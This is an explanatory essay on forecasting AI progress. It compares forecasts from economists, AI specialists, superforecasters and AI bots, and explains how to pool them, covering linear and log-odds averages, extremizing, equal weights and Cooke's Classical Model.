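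Those people may have gone into AI because they expected it to transform the economy, in which case their work didn't teach them to think that way. The results also depend on who agrees to answer. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of especially well-known ones. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance in this survey and 20% in LEAP. That gap is larger than the one between economists and AI specialists within either survey. The LEAP economists answered somewhat later, which may explain part of the gap.

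Financial interests could plausibly affect forecasts too, since people who work for AI companies often own shares in them, but these surveys are little help in measuring the effect. Karger and colleagues mostly report industry staff and policy researchers as one group. *AI 2027* forecasts progress at least as fast as most company leaders expect, though it was written by people who sell no AI products and warn that the technology is dangerous, so a financial stake isn't necessary for such forecasts. A better test would compare what the same people predicted before and after they joined a company.

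The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecaster's profession does. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in ESPAI came from members of one profession answering two versions of nearly the same question. The layout of a survey matters too. Karger and colleagues displayed past economic figures prominently beside their questions, and suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to those figures. That could be one reason four very different groups gave almost identical growth forecasts for 2030. If so, the survey may have hidden real differences between professions.

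The last rival explanation is that people make the same mistakes whatever their training. Economists and machine-learning experts overestimated AI's help to programmers by almost the same amount, and every group in LEAP underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath. A profession's habits can explain only the part of an error that other groups don't share. On the four AI results in XPT, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. Both were too low, but a bias towards the status quo would produce the gap between them. Nobody can test economists' views about very capable AI in the same way until such AI exists and businesses have had time to use it.

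## How should the groups' forecasts be weighted?

A planner with forecasts from several groups can combine them instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this pooling, and it requires a formula for combining the probabilities and a weight for each group.

### Averages, log-odds and extremizing

The most common formula is the weighted average, or linear pool:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

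Here *p*ᵢ is group *i*'s probability, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, each is 1/*n*. The main alternative averages the groups' log-odds and then converts the result back into a probability:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that averaging the log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The result is similar to the simple average unless one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the simple average is 25.5%, but the log-odds average is 9%. If anyone says 0%, the log-odds average is 0%, whatever everyone else says.

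Which formula is right depends on how the forecasters got their numbers. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions for each. The weighted average is correct when one forecaster has the right picture and nobody knows which, and the weights are then each forecaster's chance of being the one. It is wrong for two people who start from the same probability π and then each learn something independent. Their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), should multiply:

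combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π

The last factor is needed because both forecasts already include the starting probability, which would otherwise count twice.

Researchers usually don't know how much evidence forecasters share, so they often use a rougher correction called extremizing. They multiply the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. If ten people each know a different fact and each say 70%, someone who knew all ten facts would probably give a higher probability. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of how forecasters share information, that a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve a pool than to worsen it. Extremizing also improved scores in forecasting tournaments, according to studies that Tammet and colleagues cite.

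Extremizing, which means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, doesn't always help. If every forecaster is overconfident, it adds to the error. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) treats moving the pooled forecast towards 50% as an equally legitimate correction.

### Pooling the XPT forecasts

The 2022 tournament, XPT, shows how much the pooling formula can matter. The table gives pooled probabilities for the four AI results, weighting the superforecasters and experts equally. The last column gives the average log score.

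| Forecast | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY | Olympiad gold | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% | 2.3% | −2.60 |
| Domain experts | 21.4% | 25% | 43.5% | 8.6% | −1.55 |
| Simple average | 15.4% | 16.1% | 31.8% | 5.5% | −1.94 |
| Log-odds average | 14.3% | 13.9% | 30.6% | 4.5% | −2.05 |
| Extremized (γ = 2) | 2.7% | 2.5% | 16.2% | 0.2% | −3.80 |

For the Olympiad medal, the groups' log-odds were −3.75 and −2.36, which average to −3.06, or 4.5%. That was already a bad forecast. Extremizing it by doubling the log-odds gives −6.11, or about 0.2%, which is much worse than the average and worse than either group's own forecast.

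Extremizing treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts two low forecasts as two separate pieces of evidence against the event. But both groups probably gave low figures because they started from the view that such breakthroughs are rare. If both started at 2% and each then found independent reasons to go higher, the formula for independent evidence gives 9.8%, more than either group's forecast. We can't use this formula to correct the forecasts, because nobody knows what starting point the participants had in mind. The example still shows that extremizing can move the combined forecast in the wrong direction when the event is unusual.

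The simple average did best of the three pools, partly because all four events happened and it gave them the highest probabilities. Unlike an extremized pool, it can never have a worse log score than the average of its members' scores, which was −2.07 here. It can easily score worse than its best member, as it did on these questions.

### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose *n* forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides the total by *n*², which gives

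σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If the groups' errors are uncorrelated, averaging four groups' forecasts cuts the error variance to a quarter of one group's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 85%, and even a thousand groups would not bring it below 80%. The professions in LEAP gave such similar forecasts that their errors are probably closely correlated. If so, adding economists to a panel of computer scientists does little to improve a forecast about benchmarks.

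The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that the errors average zero. An error that every group shares stays in the average. Hadshar compared XPT forecasts with figures that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on training AI would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' by 6% to 20%. Epoch used 34% to 91%. A weighted average falls between the forecasts it combines, so no weighting of these two groups could have come near Epoch's range.

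Panels therefore benefit from people who think differently. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen describe an experiment in which pairs of people forecast how World Cup football teams would do. The combined forecasts of pairs with different personalities were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for pairs with similar personalities. Including different professions may not bring the same benefit if everyone has read the same news about AI.

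### Why equal weights are hard to beat

It seems obvious that more accurate forecasters should get more weight. For two forecasters whose errors average zero, the ideal weight on the first is

*w*₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the second forecaster's typical error is 20% larger than the first's. The first should get 68% of the weight. But compared with equal weights, this reduces the variance of the pooled error only from 0.91 to 0.87, in units of the first forecaster's error variance.

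That small gain is easy to lose, because a planner has to estimate the weights from past results. If the correlation is really 0.9, the formula gives the better forecaster a weight of 1.29 and the other a weight of −0.29. The planner would need a long record to know which correlation to use. Even accuracy is hard to measure on a few questions, since someone who is right 60% of the time has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer out of ten right.

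Economists use the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the finding that a plain average of forecasts repeatedly beats sophisticated weights, which in theory should do better. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review 50 years of evidence and recommend the plain average when there is little past data or when the thing being forecast has started to behave differently. Both conditions apply to AI. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their forecasts differ meaningfully.

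In the XPT, for example, the four AI results favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they are independent, but only 2.8 to 1 if they count as a single result. Someone who started with no preference and assumed that one group must have the right picture would therefore give the experts 98% or 74% of the weight. If the superforecasters then said 10% on a new AI question and the experts said 30%, equal weights would give 20%, a 74% weight on the experts would give 25%, and a 98% weight would give 30%. The record justifies leaning towards the experts, but in this example ignoring it would change a planner's forecast by at most ten percentage points.

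### Cooke's test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by testing them on "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives low, middle and high figures, meant to leave a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. On 20 questions, a calibrated expert should see about one answer below the low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure.

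If *p*ₖ is the expected share of answers in each of these four ranges and *s*ₖ is the actual share, the method calculates

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

for *N* questions. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, assuming independent questions. An information score *I* rewards narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* falls below a cut-off.

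This weighting can be very harsh. If an expert's four ranges contain 0, 6, 9 and 5 of the results, with the last five above the expert's high figure, *T* is 11.2 and *C* is about 0.011. An equally informative expert with a perfect 1, 9, 9 and 1 gets a *C* of 1, and so about 95 times the weight.

Forecasters of AI could easily have five such misses for a single reason if many of the questions depend on how fast language models improve. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, calculated that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example are worth 12 independent ones, the unlucky expert's *C* rises to about 0.08, and the other expert gets 12 times as much weight instead of 95 times. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem,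 because Calleo found that if every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones.

Budescu and Chen cite comparisons in which Cooke's weights often beat both equal weights and the single best expert. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that one comparison, covering 45 studies, tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours any method that adjusts its weights to the data. Short tests are another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. XPT has 38 scored questions, only a few of them about AI.

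### Who improves the crowd?

Budescu and Chen don't use a separate test. They ask how the crowd's score would change if one person left. With Brier scores, where lower is better, forecaster *j*'s contribution is

*c*ⱼ = average of (crowd's score without *j* − crowd's score with *j*)

Each forecaster with a positive contribution gets a weight in proportion to it, and the others get none. An inaccurate forecaster can still get a weight if their errors tend to go in the opposite direction from everyone else's. An accurate forecaster who repeats the majority view may contribute very little.

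On the four AI results in XPT, the simple average of the two groups' forecasts has a Brier score of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the experts alone and 0.82 for the superforecasters alone. The experts' contribution is therefore about +0.12 and the superforecasters' about −0.11, so the method would drop the superforecasters from forecasts about AI. It would instead drop the experts from forecasts of the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The two groups' medians average $4.00 a kilogram, which is closer to the true price of $7.50 than the experts' median of $3.50.

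In the published version of the paper, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, the method beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy in a test where 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a geopolitical tournament that lasted several years. Those forecasters had many varied questions on which to show their worth, but four closely linked AI results aren't enough to justify giving any group a weight of zero.

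### Giving each group part of the question

The groups could instead be weighted by type of question. AI specialists and trend models would forecast what AI will be able to do. The experts did better than the superforecasters on XPT's AI questions, and the mostly AI-focused forecasters in Epoch AI's study were close on several of the 2025 benchmarks. Economists would forecast the effects of AI at each level of ability, because they know how businesses adopt technology and how labour markets respond. Superforecasters would forecast events in the next year or so, such as whether a law will pass, and check that everyone's probabilities are consistent.

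The law of total probability joins the parts. For an event *E* and three possible levels of AI progress,

P(*E*) = P(slow) × P(*E* if slow) + P(moderate) × P(*E* if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(*E* if rapid)

Suppose *E* is unemployment above 10% in 2030. The specialists put the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 30%, 50% and 20%. The economists put the chance of *E* in those three cases at 3%, 5% and 20%. The combined probability of *E* is 0.9% + 2.5% + 4%, or 7.4%.

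Superforecasters could then look for contradictions. If the same economists put the overall chance at 2% when asked directly, that would contradict their scenario forecasts, which were all at least 3%. An overall answer of 4% would be consistent, but only if they expected much slower AI progress than the specialists did, and the panel would then know where the two groups disagreed.

The method also shows how much an error in one part changes the answer. If the specialists have underestimated AI again, and the true chances are 15%, 35% and 50%, the answer rises from 7.4% to 12.2% with no change in the economics.

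### The case against this division

Economists have no record of forecasting the effects of very capable AI. LEAP's median economist expected growth of 3% a year by 2030 with rapid AI progress, while the median computer scientist expected 5%. No past result supports choosing the economists' figure.

That choice matters more as rapid progress becomes more likely. The table assumes growth of 2.4% a year without rapid progress. The 15% chance is the median computer scientist's estimate, and the 60% chance represents the view of someone much more confident about AI.

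| Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth, economists' effect | Expected growth, computer scientists' effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

"AI specialists" is a vague category too. It could mean the conference authors who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem around 2054, or the newsletter readers who almost exactly predicted the 2025 score on FrontierMath. A planner who trusts specialists still has to choose which ones, and forecasts differ more among specialists than among the professions in LEAP.

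AI's abilities can't be fully separated from its effects either. AI companies use revenue to buy computing power, so faster adoption can speed up AI progress, and a political backlash could slow it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections to explain a related difficulty with "if" questions. If a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, a forecast of the economy "if the party wins" will be gloomy even if the party does no harm. Similarly, a forecast of growth "if AI progress is rapid" may be high partly because rapid progress is more likely when investment is already booming.

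The XPT superforecasters gave contradictory answers about explosive growth, which weakens the case for using superforecasters to check consistency. They may also learn habits from near-term questions that work badly over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but may be a bad one for the next few decades.

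Finally, the group that expects faster progress can change. By spring 2026, the superforecasters in LEAP expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. A weighting rule based on the 2022 results would have given the superforecasters' forecasts less weight just as they were moving in the direction the evidence supported.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on one group alone for any question, but the division is still useful for separating disagreements. A compromise would be to set the weights halfway between equal weighting and complete reliance on the preferred group, which means 75% and 25% when there are two groups. On the Olympiad medal, this would have raised the pooled forecast from 5.5% to 7%, which is better but still far too low.

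### AI systems on the panel

Planners can now add AI systems to the panel. These systems search for news, produce several forecasts and combine them, at a small fraction of the cost of hiring people. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses "dataset" questions about how published series such as share prices will change, and "market" questions from prediction platforms.

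In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The lack of a significant difference makes equal accuracy plausible but doesn't establish it, and the Institute hadn't collected new forecasts from superforecasters since 2024.

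Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human scores came from individuals working mostly alone in July 2024, with little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been shown. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based sources. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions.

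The complaint about copying also applies to people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, found that the superforecasters had seen the market prices too. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they were given. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to showing that they could beat it. Without the price, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly.

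A forecasting system that relies on market prices adds little to a panel that already includes those prices. In the variance formula, it is a new member whose correlation with the market is close to 1. Even if its forecast is very accurate, averaging it in mostly counts the market twice.

Metaculus offers a more recent comparison. It runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots don't see the professionals' forecasts. The score below is the bot team's average lead per question, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

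| Tournament | Ten best bots against ten professionals |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals had outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes a forecasting bot, reports that bots also held five of the top ten places in the summer's open Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

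These tournaments also test equal weighting. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus pools most answers by taking the median, which limits the influence of a few wild forecasts but not of a large number of poor ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly reports that, in panels of language models, equal weights were competitive when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights did better once unreliable models joined. Equal weighting works best after the weakest members are removed, and identifying them takes much less data than estimating precise weights. Variety also helps. The bot that came 11th in the spring included one model because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

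Hardly any of this evidence is about AI progress. ForecastBench's dataset questions cover armed conflict, the economy, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. Metaculus includes questions about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March 2026, but all those in its spring tournament resolved within about five months. Metaculus's analysis of that tournament compares scores by question format, not subject, so a bot could match the professionals overall and still be much worse at forecasting AI.

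AI systems may also share the superforecasters' bias. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own test bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice on most short-run questions, but the same habit probably hurt superforecasters on AI. The best bots come from other developers and may have different instructions. Even so, Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, so averaging their forecasts would also have given 5%.

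AI systems could be most useful for answering the many "if" questions needed to apply the law of total probability, because they can answer hundreds of them for little money. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The Institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens instead.
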